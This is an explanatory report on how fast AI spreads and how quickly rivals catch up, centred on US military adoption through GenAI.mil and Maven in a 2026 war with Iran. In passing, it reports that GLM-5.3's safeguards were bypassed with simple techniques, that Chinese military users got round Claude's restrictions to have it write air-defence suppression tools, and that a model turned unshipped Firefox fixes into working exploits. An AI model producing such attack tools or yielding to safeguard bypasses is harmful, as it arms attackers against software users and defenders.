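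Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is fundamentally different, because it replaces workers and might drive its own spread. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, a model that writes software can do some of the work of connecting itself to a firm's data. If models become good at this, the history of electricity will be a poor guide to how fast they spread.

### How many people use AI, and how much

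AI has already reached users much faster than electricity did. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age population used generative AI by the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3 per cent a quarter earlier, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The figure was 18.8 per cent in the second quarter, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). AI reached people through computers and phones they already had, while electricity first needed power stations, cables and motors.

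The United States developed most of the leading models but ranked 21st in using generative AI in the second quarter. About 33.0 per cent of its working-age adults used it, far below the 70.1 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3 per cent in Singapore. Microsoft estimates these shares from activity on its own products. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, so the figures are a poor test of China's diffusion deficit. They also include people who use AI only for trivial tasks, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe.

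Measured AI use among American businesses depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). When the bureau began asking about any business function in November 2025, the measured rate jumped immediately to 17.3 per cent, and it had risen to 24.6 per cent by the survey that ended on 4 October 2026, as charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. AI use is much more common in large firms. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) calculates a rate of 40.7 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8 per cent for those with 20 to 49.

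Other counts are much higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. This measures payment rather than use in the past fortnight, and the two figures probably cover different kinds of firm. By either measure, AI has spread quickly for a technology that most businesses had never used four years earlier.

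Measures of how much firms use AI, and what they gain from it, are far less impressive. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. AI was in use at 69 per cent of their firms, and more than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly. But the executives averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week, and nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

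The Census Bureau found something similar in the winter of 2025–26, when 95.7 per cent of firms reported no effect on their total employment. Employment is a rough measure of integration, though, because a firm can change how it works without changing the size of its workforce.

These two kinds of evidence explain why people who compare AI with electricity can reach opposite conclusions. The figure of 55 per cent for American factories in 1919 was electric motors' share of the power used. The AI figures mostly count firms or people who have used AI at all. The nearest equivalent would be the share of work that AI does, and 1.5 hours is less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. By that rough measure, AI in early 2026 was about where electric motors had been in 1899. But hours of use probably understate the share, because an AI agent can work for a long time after a brief instruction. The survey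 also predates the models of late 2026. AI has clearly reached users faster than electricity did. It might also change how they work faster, but the productivity reports do not yet show this.

The Pentagon's user count for GenAI.mil also doesn't measure how deeply units use AI. A measure of deep use would be the share of planning, maintenance or intelligence work that units do differently because of AI.

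### When it makes sense to wait

Shallow use can also be a sensible choice while models are improving fast. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a paper from the venture capital firm Omega Venture Partners, models a firm that can deploy AI now, wait a year, or run a small pilot before deciding. The yearly benefit is the firm's skill with AI multiplied by the quality of the model it uses. Full deployment has a large one-off cost that the firm cannot recover. A firm that deploys now benefits immediately, but it may have built its system so closely around today's model that it captures only part of next year's improvement.

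Suppose, for example, that today's model has a quality of 10, the firm's skill is 1 and deployment costs 12. A pilot costs 2, brings no benefit this year and raises the firm's skill to 1.2. A rigid system captures 20 per cent of the improvement in next year's model, and a modular one, in which the firm can easily swap the model, captures 80 per cent. The table gives the firm's total gain over two years, after costs.

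| Quality of next year's model | Deploy now, rigid system | Deploy now, modular system | Wait | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| 25 | 11 | 20 | 13 | 16 |

The firm should deploy now if AI progresses slowly, even if its system is rigid. Fast progress makes a rigid system the worst choice, even though it also makes AI worth more to the firm. In that case, piloting is better than waiting, because the firm can buy a better model next year but cannot buy experience with its own data and staff. If the firm can build a modular system, it should deploy now whether progress is slow or fast. Uncertainty is another reason to wait, because a firm that hasn't yet paid for deployment can still decide not to deploy if next year's model disappoints.

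Interwar navies faced the same choice between what Tewari calls a rigid system, such as Britain's four early carriers, and a pilot, such as the American war games at Newport.

Low use is therefore hard to interpret. It may come from old habits and a shortage of engineers, as the theory of general-purpose technologies suggests, or from a reasonable decision not to build around a model that will soon be out of date. Researchers could tell these apart if models become easy to replace, because firms that were waiting on purpose should then move quickly, while firms held back by habits or missing skills should not. For now the two explanations fit the survey results about equally well, since a business running a careful pilot also reports few hours of use and no effect on productivity.

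Tewari's result is theoretical and leaves out competitors. It also covers only two periods, so it leaves out the case of a firm that always waits for the next model and never deploys. Both omissions matter more for armed forces, because a company that waits a year loses some profit, but an army that waits may have to fight before it is ready. Watson-Watt accepted a second-rate radar for that reason, and Britain had it working when the bombers came.

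## How long does a lead in AI research last?

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight AI model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, was about three months behind the best model on public sale. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, bases this figure on an index from Artificial Analysis that combines many tests into one score. He takes an open-weight model's score and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

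The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. By December, 93 days had passed since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. This gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, and it was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Customers could use Kimi through Moonshot's own service from 23 October, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, when the gap was 52 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind in December. Because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, people often use this gap as a rough measure of how far China trails the United States.

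The research group Epoch AI makes the same kind of comparison with its own index. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. Epoch AI likens the four-month gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap in hacking ability is longer. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

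The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability on short tasks and in simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave results for GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In one simulated attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

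| Test | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General index (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Hacking index (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attack (AISI) | July 2026 | Just under 7 months |

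Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months in hacking, so followers were catching up. Later in 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. AISI concludes from this result in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap has "broadly held" since July.

All these figures are backward-looking. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Anthropic's newest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's index, 31 points above Kimi. Nobody can measure how long an open model will take to reach 368 until one does. A general who wants to know how long today's advantage will last needs that second figure, but can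 only guess it from past gaps.

### Why a benchmark gap can mislead

A follower that is close behind on average can still be far behind on the task that matters. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind at release on Raschka's general index. The British institute and its American counterpart then jointly tested its hacking ability for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). By contrast, GLM-5.2 was less far behind in hacking than overall. When NIST tested it, its hacking ability resembled that of a model from February 2026, and its overall ability that of one from December 2025.

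Public tests probably make followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions but only four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can train towards questions they have seen, or the questions may end up in the training data by accident. In his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert suspects that a leading index represents the true frontier poorly. He expects open models to stay close behind only in coding, because programmers have published huge amounts of code and a computer can check automatically whether a program works. Neither is true of planning a campaign or judging an intelligence report, so open models may be further behind in much military work than they are in general.

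How much a lead of a given length matters also depends on how fast the field is progressing. On Epoch AI's furniture test, the best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. If the rise was steady, a model seven months behind would have scored about 36 points lower than the leader. In a field where progress had stalled, a model seven months behind would score almost as well as the leader.

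Other features of the tests exaggerate the leader's advantage. AISI did not tune its set-up to each open model and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Open models are also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. V4-Pro did not get as far, but on short tasks that it always solved, it cost 28 cents a task, compared with $12.50 for the closed model of similar ability. An army with thousands of routine jobs might prefer the cheaper model for most of them.

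The leading country's armed forces may not have its best model, either. In October, Willison found Kimi K3.1 Pro in second place on another Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google. The Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products from its national security systems at the time, so much of the American military could not use the only American model that ranked above Kimi.

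China's best model may be one that outsiders cannot download, since companies such as Alibaba have begun to keep more of their work closed. The gap between open and closed models is therefore only a proxy for the gap between the two countries, and could overstate it.

### The lead that outsiders cannot see

Developers test every model internally before releasing it, and they may keep a dangerous one private for much longer. Raschka acknowledges that laboratories may have reached his index scores earlier with private models, but there seems to be no public measurement of how much earlier.

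The case of Claude Mythos Preview suggests that a lead may last about five months. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders because it judged this ability too risky for general release. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models "have now arrived". They meant GLM-5.3, which was available for download and whose safeguards they could bypass with simple techniques in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts.

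The five-month figure needs some care because Fasano and colleagues published their analysis for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. Two models can also have strong ability of the same kind without being equally capable. The five months start at the announcement, but Anthropic had the model before then, so its full lead was longer by an unknown amount.

Followers have unreleased models too, which partly cancels the effect:

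lead between internal models = public lead + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

If the leader holds each model back for five months and the follower for one, a public gap of three months corresponds to an internal gap of seven. The extra four months benefit armed forces only if they can use the model before its release. Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon place liaison staff inside AI companies and, when the staff see a breakthrough coming, agree with the company on a period of exclusive military access. This would help only if the forces could do something useful with the model in those few months.

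### How followers catch up

Followers tend to close the gap in bursts. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, describes one lab jumping ahead and the others working out how. In December 2024, for example, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 came within about a point and a half of it on a composite of four tests.

They manage this with far less computing power. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies Zhipu and MiniMax combined. Ho asks whether any method of catching up could offset a tenfold disadvantage. Such a method would have to help the follower much more than the leader, because an improvement that both sides share leaves the ratio unchanged.

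Competitors can learn a good deal from published research and products. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months. Knowing that something is possible helps a follower because it can then fund one approach instead of many. But even a follower that knew every detail on release day would still need perhaps three months for a training run. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out, so it had probably been developing most of the same abilities in parallel.

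Researchers who change employers take unwritten knowledge with them. This probably helps China less than it helps rival American companies. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. Leaders can also hire from followers and read their papers.

Distillation helps the follower more. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records the answers, including any visible reasoning, and trains its own model on them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller one, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

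How much of the original model's ability a student model acquires depends on the student's size. The table gives Ho's figures for DeepSeek-R1 and three smaller models trained on its answers.

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
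| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Ho tentatively estimates that distillation lets a follower get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. Distilled models often do better on the tests they were trained for than on other work. To reason well in many settings, a model also has to learn from its own trial and error, and the follower must run that training at its own expense.

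Elbaum gives distillation more weight, calling it a major driver of the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models. He cites the Arena leaderboard, where the American advantage shrank from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. But Arena ranks models by users' votes, which may not reflect large differences between models. Ho notes that voters preferred GPT-5 to its much smaller version, GPT-5 mini, only about 56 per cent of the time, although the smaller model was considerably worse on some tests. Distillation clearly helps followers, but Elbaum's figure doesn't show that it accounts for most of their progress.

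Theft could be the fastest way to catch up, because a thief could run a stolen model immediately, even one the developer had never released. It is hard to judge how much theft has helped rivals so far, because thieves have no reason to disclose it and victims may not notice it.

### Chinese military use of American models

In a July 2026 investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, most collected by the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army widely used distillation, and some trained Chinese models on the output of American ones.

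PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, wanted a model that could handle sensitive military source code. Its researchers considered foreign models unsuitable for classified work. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training examples for a system that monitors social media.

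Neither model was at the frontier by 2025, when the PLA unit published its paper. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022. The papers are therefore weak evidence that distillation brings the PLA close to the frontier, and they describe research rather than equipment in service. They are better evidence about integration. The unit used an old, cheap model to get useful AI onto a closed network. Other Chinese military researchers used distillation to shrink image-recognition models so that they could run on drones and keep working after communications failed.

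Using a leader's product is simpler than copying it, and the follower has no lag while access lasts. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that Claude wrote 16 tools for suppressing air defences, aimed at Taiwan, and helped draft specifications for defence against torpedoes. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so these users had got round its restrictions. A company can close such accounts once it finds them, so this access is unreliable for anything an army needs in wartime, although code that Claude has already written keeps working.

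### What could make a lead last longer

Computing power is the leader's clearest advantage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, and that the amount of new capacity doubles every nine months. If China's total grew at that rate, it would take about two years to reach the present American level. The measured gap between models is only a few months, so followers must be making up most of the difference through efficiency, copying and chips they rent abroad.

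To preserve that advantage, the United States has restricted sales of high-end AI chips to China since 2022, and in 2026 Congress was considering tighter limits on chipmaking equipment. Ho thinks that these export controls, and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production, make it unlikely that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap may be "actually widening". Elbaum replies that chip controls cannot protect a lead that rivals can close through distillation.

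The measurements don't settle the matter, because the general gap on Epoch AI's index grew from three months to four while AISI's gap in hacking shrank. Export controls have evidently not produced a lead of several years, but the gap might have been shorter without them. They may also delay a rival's armed forces in putting a good model to work, because a country with few chips has trouble running models for large numbers of users. In the fielded-lead formula, the controls would then lengthen the rival's integration time as well as the research lead.

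Secrecy lengthens a lead because followers can no longer learn from the leading model's answers. A laboratory can publish less, hide its models' reasoning, or sell only to selected customers. But a model with few users earns less, and its developer learns less from how people use it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests that training directly on users' feedback could become the first technical area in which closed laboratories clearly dominate. A company that hid its best model to prevent distillation would give up some of that advantage.

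AI that speeds up AI research could widen the gap even if the ratio of the two sides' computing power stayed the same, because the leader has better AI to help with research and more chips to run it on. In April 2026, Ho thought this effect was noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years.

### How much integration time would cancel the lead?

By the fielded-lead formula, a rival cancels a three-month research lead by integrating three months faster than the leader. The table uses an assumed integration time of 24 months for the leader.

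| Research lead | Where the figure comes from | Rival draws level if it integrates in |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Raschka's general index | 21 months |
| 4 months | Epoch AI's general index | 20 months |
| 7 months | Upper end of the 2026 hacking gaps | 17 months |
| 10 months | Upper end of the gap on private tests | 14 months |

In the first case the rival has to be only an eighth faster. ChatGPT took nearly nine months to get onto the Pentagon's AI portal, about three times as long as the general research lead. When both rivals need years to reorganise, a lead of three or four months will rarely decide which of them fields a capability first.

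A research lead still has some value once both sides can quickly slot a new model into their systems, because the leader will usually be running a model that is a few months newer. How much that helps depends on the task and on whether the older model can already do it.

Hacking is the main exception, because a model that finds flaws in software can be useful within days. A research lead of six months is long by comparison. During its months of limited release, Mythos Preview helped defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But defenders still have to get the repairs to users. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet sent out. For about $1,000 each, the model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser.

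## What has rapid adoption done for the US military?

When rivals have similar models and need years to use them well, a force gains more by integrating faster than by getting a slightly better model. The Pentagon's AI strategy memo of January 2026 follows that reasoning. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to treat "cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables". He left most of the invention to American companies and wanted their models in use within 30 days of public release.

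The memo mostly sets deadlines. Offices had 30 days to hand over catalogues of their data and 60 days to submit plans for hiring AI specialists. A new Barrier Removal Board could waive internal rules that slowed adoption. Service chiefs and commanders had to name officers as AI leads. These officers were to change fighting concepts along with the tools, and a senior official was to report to Hegseth on the new concepts every quarter.

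Under Hegseth, usage and "mission impact" were also to be the main basis for funding AI projects, and exercises that made no meaningful use of AI could lose funding. This gives commanders a strong reason to try AI, but also a reason to use it where it doesn't help. It also makes it harder to justify exercises in which staff practise working without AI.

Seven "pace-setting projects" were supposed to lead adoption. Each had a single accountable leader, who had to show progress to the deputy secretary every month. The intended users had to give a first demonstration within six months, by 9 July. *Agent Network*, an August 2026 article from Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors, describes the projects' progress.

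| Project | Aim | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | New ways to fight with and against AI | Small drone trial in January, larger one scheduled for June |
| Agent Network | AI agents that give commanders options in battle | Announced in June, with three commands as first partners |
| Ender's Foundry | Better simulations | Aim only |
| Open Arsenal | Turning technical intelligence into weapons within hours | Aim only |
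| Project Grant | More flexible ways to deter an enemy | Aim only |
| GenAI.mil | Commercial models for all staff | In use, with 1.2 million users by April |
| Enterprise Agents | A method for building office agents | Aim only |

### What the Pentagon delivered

Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for the projects' first demonstrations and had said nothing about their status. That seems too sweeping a claim about all seven, since more than a million people were already using GenAI.mil. Under the memo, the projects were also to be demonstrated to senior officials, who may have seen some demonstrations that the public did not. Still, announcing a launch does not amount to a demonstration by users. In the January trial of Swarm Forge, troops sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks, which falls far short of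 a tested method of fighting with swarms.

The 30-day rule has worked poorly for new suppliers, though ChatGPT's wait of nearly nine months was short by Pentagon standards. According to Kane and Chaudhry, certifying that a system is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and in a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, nobody reported a time under six months. Congress has told the services to accept one another's certifications, but offices often repeat the whole review.

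Computing capacity limits adoption, as approval does. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September that the department lacked the capacity to put AI into everything. He wanted models sized for each job to reduce running costs (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). This fits poorly with a strategy of giving everyone the newest model. Where a smaller model can do most of the work, the Pentagon gains little from having the best one.

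### Counting the users

Before GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, about 80,000 people in the Department of War used generative AI, mostly on models built in-house. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that people had not known where to find AI tools or what the rules allowed. Once they had a portal and clear permission, more than a million tried it within two months, according to the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. The programme clearly succeeded in giving ordinary staff access to AI.

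It is less clear how many of them use it regularly. In June, Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026), and news reports such as *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) repeated this as a count of daily users. But in September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said that 1.7 million people had used the portal and that about 500,000 of them used it nearly every day. That same week, a senior official spoke of more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

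| Date in 2026 | Official figure | What it seems to count |
|---|---|---|
| February | Over 1 million | Everyone who had used it |
| June | 1.5 million | Daily users, according to Michael |
| July | Almost 1.7 million | Everyone who had used it |
| September | 1.7 million | Everyone who had used it |
| September | About 500,000 | People who used it nearly every day |
| September | Over 2 million | Users in one week |

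At least one of the September figures is wrong, out of date or a count of something else, such as visits, because the portal cannot have had more users in one week than in its whole history. Mazol's figure of half a million daily users looks the most believable. The Department of War reported that over 1.6 million people had sent "tens of millions" of prompts in the first six months, or roughly 12 to 60 each. If 1.5 million people had each sent one prompt every working day, they would have sent more than 30 million in a single month. Half a million daily users would fit the total much better, and would be about one in six of the people entitled to use the portal.

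A count of daily users doesn't measure what they achieve. The official release also claimed that AI had cut many tasks "from months to days", but gave no error rates or comparison with staff who worked without it. The number of AI agents is even harder to interpret. Staff built more than 100,000 within five weeks of getting a tool for building them, but some may have only been trying out the tool and never used their agents again.

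The Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps commanders choose targets, is closer to the fighting. It grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Mazol said that commands wanted it after seeing it work in the Iran war. That may well be true, but some people probably had little choice. Stanley said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*), and anyone who relied on one of those had to switch. Officials gave no figure for Maven's daily users.

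### Maven in the war with Iran

The 2026 war with Iran is the best evidence so far of what AI adoption does for American forces in combat. The Pentagon had been developing the Maven platform since 2017, mostly around computer vision, which picks out objects such as vehicles in images. Maven combines these detections with other intelligence, and operators use it to prepare and rank possible targets. Claude was added much later and made the operators' work faster.

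People still have to approve each strike. Kane and Chaudhry point out that US targeting doctrine requires a positive identification, an estimate of civilian harm and a legal review. A system may therefore process more targets than commanders can properly review or aircraft can hit.

In the first 24 hours, Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. Kane and Chaudhry describe this as more than double the pace of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The pace then slowed. If US forces struck about 1,000 of the campaign's 13,000 targets on the first day, they averaged about 325 a day over the remaining 37 days.

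The processing figures that Steckler cites from an intelligence official can be set against that total.

| | Targets a day | Over 38 days |
|---|---|---|
| Processing without computer vision | Under 100 | Under 3,800 |
| Processing with computer vision | 1,000 | 38,000 |
| Processing with computer vision and Claude | 5,000 | 190,000 |
| Strikes in the war | About 340 | 13,000 |

On these figures, the older way of working could not have supplied enough targets for the campaign, but Maven with computer vision alone could have supplied almost three times as many as US forces struck. Claude then added far more capacity than anyone used. It may have mattered on the first day, when demand was close to the limit of the older system, and it may have saved time or helped staff choose better targets. But it seems unlikely to have greatly increased the number of strikes over the whole campaign.

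This calculation is rough because staff may have to process many possible targets to find one worth striking. Commanders could also have listed fixed sites such as air bases before the war, so even the slow method might have achieved more than the table suggests. It is also unclear what the figure of 5,000 represents. Steckler's official attributes the rise to Claude, while Kane and Chaudhry attribute it to Project Maven as a whole and describe 5,000 as the number for a single day.

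Public statements give different impressions of which AI did the work. In September, Stanley credited Maven and algorithms that "we're developing", and his reported remarks don't mention Claude. By then the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products from its classified systems, so officials had little reason to praise them. Steckler also notes reports that Claude played a part in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but nobody has said publicly what it did.

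Claude's removal could show how much the particular model matters. If Maven processes targets as fast with a replacement, most of its speed comes from language models in general and from the platform, including its data connections and trained operators. A large drop in speed would mean the choice of model matters more. The Pentagon presumably has the figures to compare, but the comparison would be valid only if the demands of the war were similar before and after the change.

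The supply of bombs, missiles and aircraft also limits the number of strikes. A force with 5,000 targets can still make only 340 strikes a day if that is all its weapons allow. Stanley told the same audience that the military was "really good" at the tactical use of AI but not at connecting its supply data back to the factories. He asked whether supply chains could support such a pace for months or years. Faster targeting seems to have moved the shortage from targets to supplies, where the Pentagon has done less integration.

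Maven processes targets quickly, but in 2024 tests by the 18th Airborne Corps it identified objects correctly only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The system has changed since then, and the gap may have closed. But Kane and Chaudhry report that nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of its identifications were correct during the Iran campaign. Without that figure, it is unclear whether processing a record number of targets produced a lot of useful work or a lot of mistakes for people to catch.

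### The school at Minab

One US strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Kane and Chaudhry put the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Steckler writes that the strike killed over 175 children and teachers. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, said his forces followed the law of armed conflict "to a T". The military opened a formal investigation, but Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that the Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November.

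The cause is in dispute. Kane and Chaudhry say that the evidence available in August pointed to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a distinct error by an AI system. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials also blamed ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

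These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a database still listed the building as a military site. A model that ranked it as a target would have worked as designed, and its developer could truthfully say that the software had not malfunctioned. Staff who trusted the ranking without rechecking the site would still have relied on AI too much. This would be a failure of integration, because the military had connected a fast system to bad data and had not given people the time or responsibility to check that data.

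Outdated intelligence has also led to mistaken strikes without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had the wrong location for their intended target. To find out whether AI contributed to the mistake at Minab, investigators would need to establish when someone last updated the record for the building, what Maven showed the operators, how long each reviewer spent on it and what happened to any warnings. They could then compare this with how the same staff handled similar targets at a slower pace. The strike is good evidence that the targeting system as a whole failed badly, but how much AI contributed will remain unclear until the Pentagon publishes such details.

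### Faster strikes without strategic success

Steckler concludes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the air strikes but "neither led to strategic success nor changed the nature of how America fights". He compares the number of targets to the numbers of sorties and bombs in Vietnam, which also rose without bringing victory. A bombing campaign can destroy its targets without forcing a government to concede.

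This is a judgment about one war, and Steckler doesn't set out a measure of strategic success. He also can't show how the campaign would have gone with slower targeting, and it might have achieved even less. His conclusion still matters to the argument about integration, because the Pentagon integrated Maven well enough to use it every day in a large campaign. By Steckler's account, the Iran campaign nevertheless fell short of what Horowitz calls a military innovation, because American forces used AI to do more of what they already did.

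The war is also weak evidence of how a war between equals would go. Iran had no comparable AI system and could do little to stop American aircraft, so the war did not test whether Maven would keep working against an enemy who could jam its links, feed it false data or strike the computers it runs on.

### Eight barriers to adoption

In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, Steckler examines what will slow the spread of AI through the US military, using autonomous drones as his main example. He draws on his own service and on interviews with about ten people, including officials, an American boat-maker and a Ukrainian soldier. This method is good for explaining how a programme fails, but it cannot measure how often each cause is responsible. He groups the causes into eight barriers.

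| Barrier | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that can run on a drone do about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions |
| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treated drones as assistants to helicopters |
| Bureaucratic processes | Two separate offices managed one drone, one for the aircraft and one for its munition |
| Political obstacles | Congress blocked the Air Force from retiring an old drone for over a decade |
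| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer said that building drones in America costs 100 times more |
| Testing and evaluation | An unmanned helicopter flew within a year of its contract, but took six more to clear for operations |
| Integration complexities | Units received new drones with no guidance on how to fight with them |
| Oversight constraints | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited up to an hour for permission to fire |

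Several of these barriers cause delay but also protect people. Steckler wants to modernise testing and oversight but keep them, since soldiers will not use a system they don't trust. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, the captain of one warship delayed installing an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Without doctrine or training, the captain had little basis for trusting it.

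Steckler's most detailed example comes from his own branch, Army aviation. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired drones with Apache helicopters. Its commander said that the share of successful missions rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95. The task force constantly changed its equipment and methods, and used drones for whatever the mission needed. In 2014 the Army began experimenting with a similar pairing as a stopgap for scout helicopters it was giving up. It chose an ageing drone, the Shadow, and put helicopter pilots in charge of it. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle. The pilots were already busy and did not want to manage it too, and some units deployed without theirs.

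The Army nevertheless kept the arrangement until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Officers who reported success did well, and those who saw the problems had no good way to report them. Murray found the same fault in the French army of the 1930s, whose high command decided in advance what lessons to draw. Judging AI projects by how much units use them can also mislead, because the Shadow would have scored well on that measure for years.

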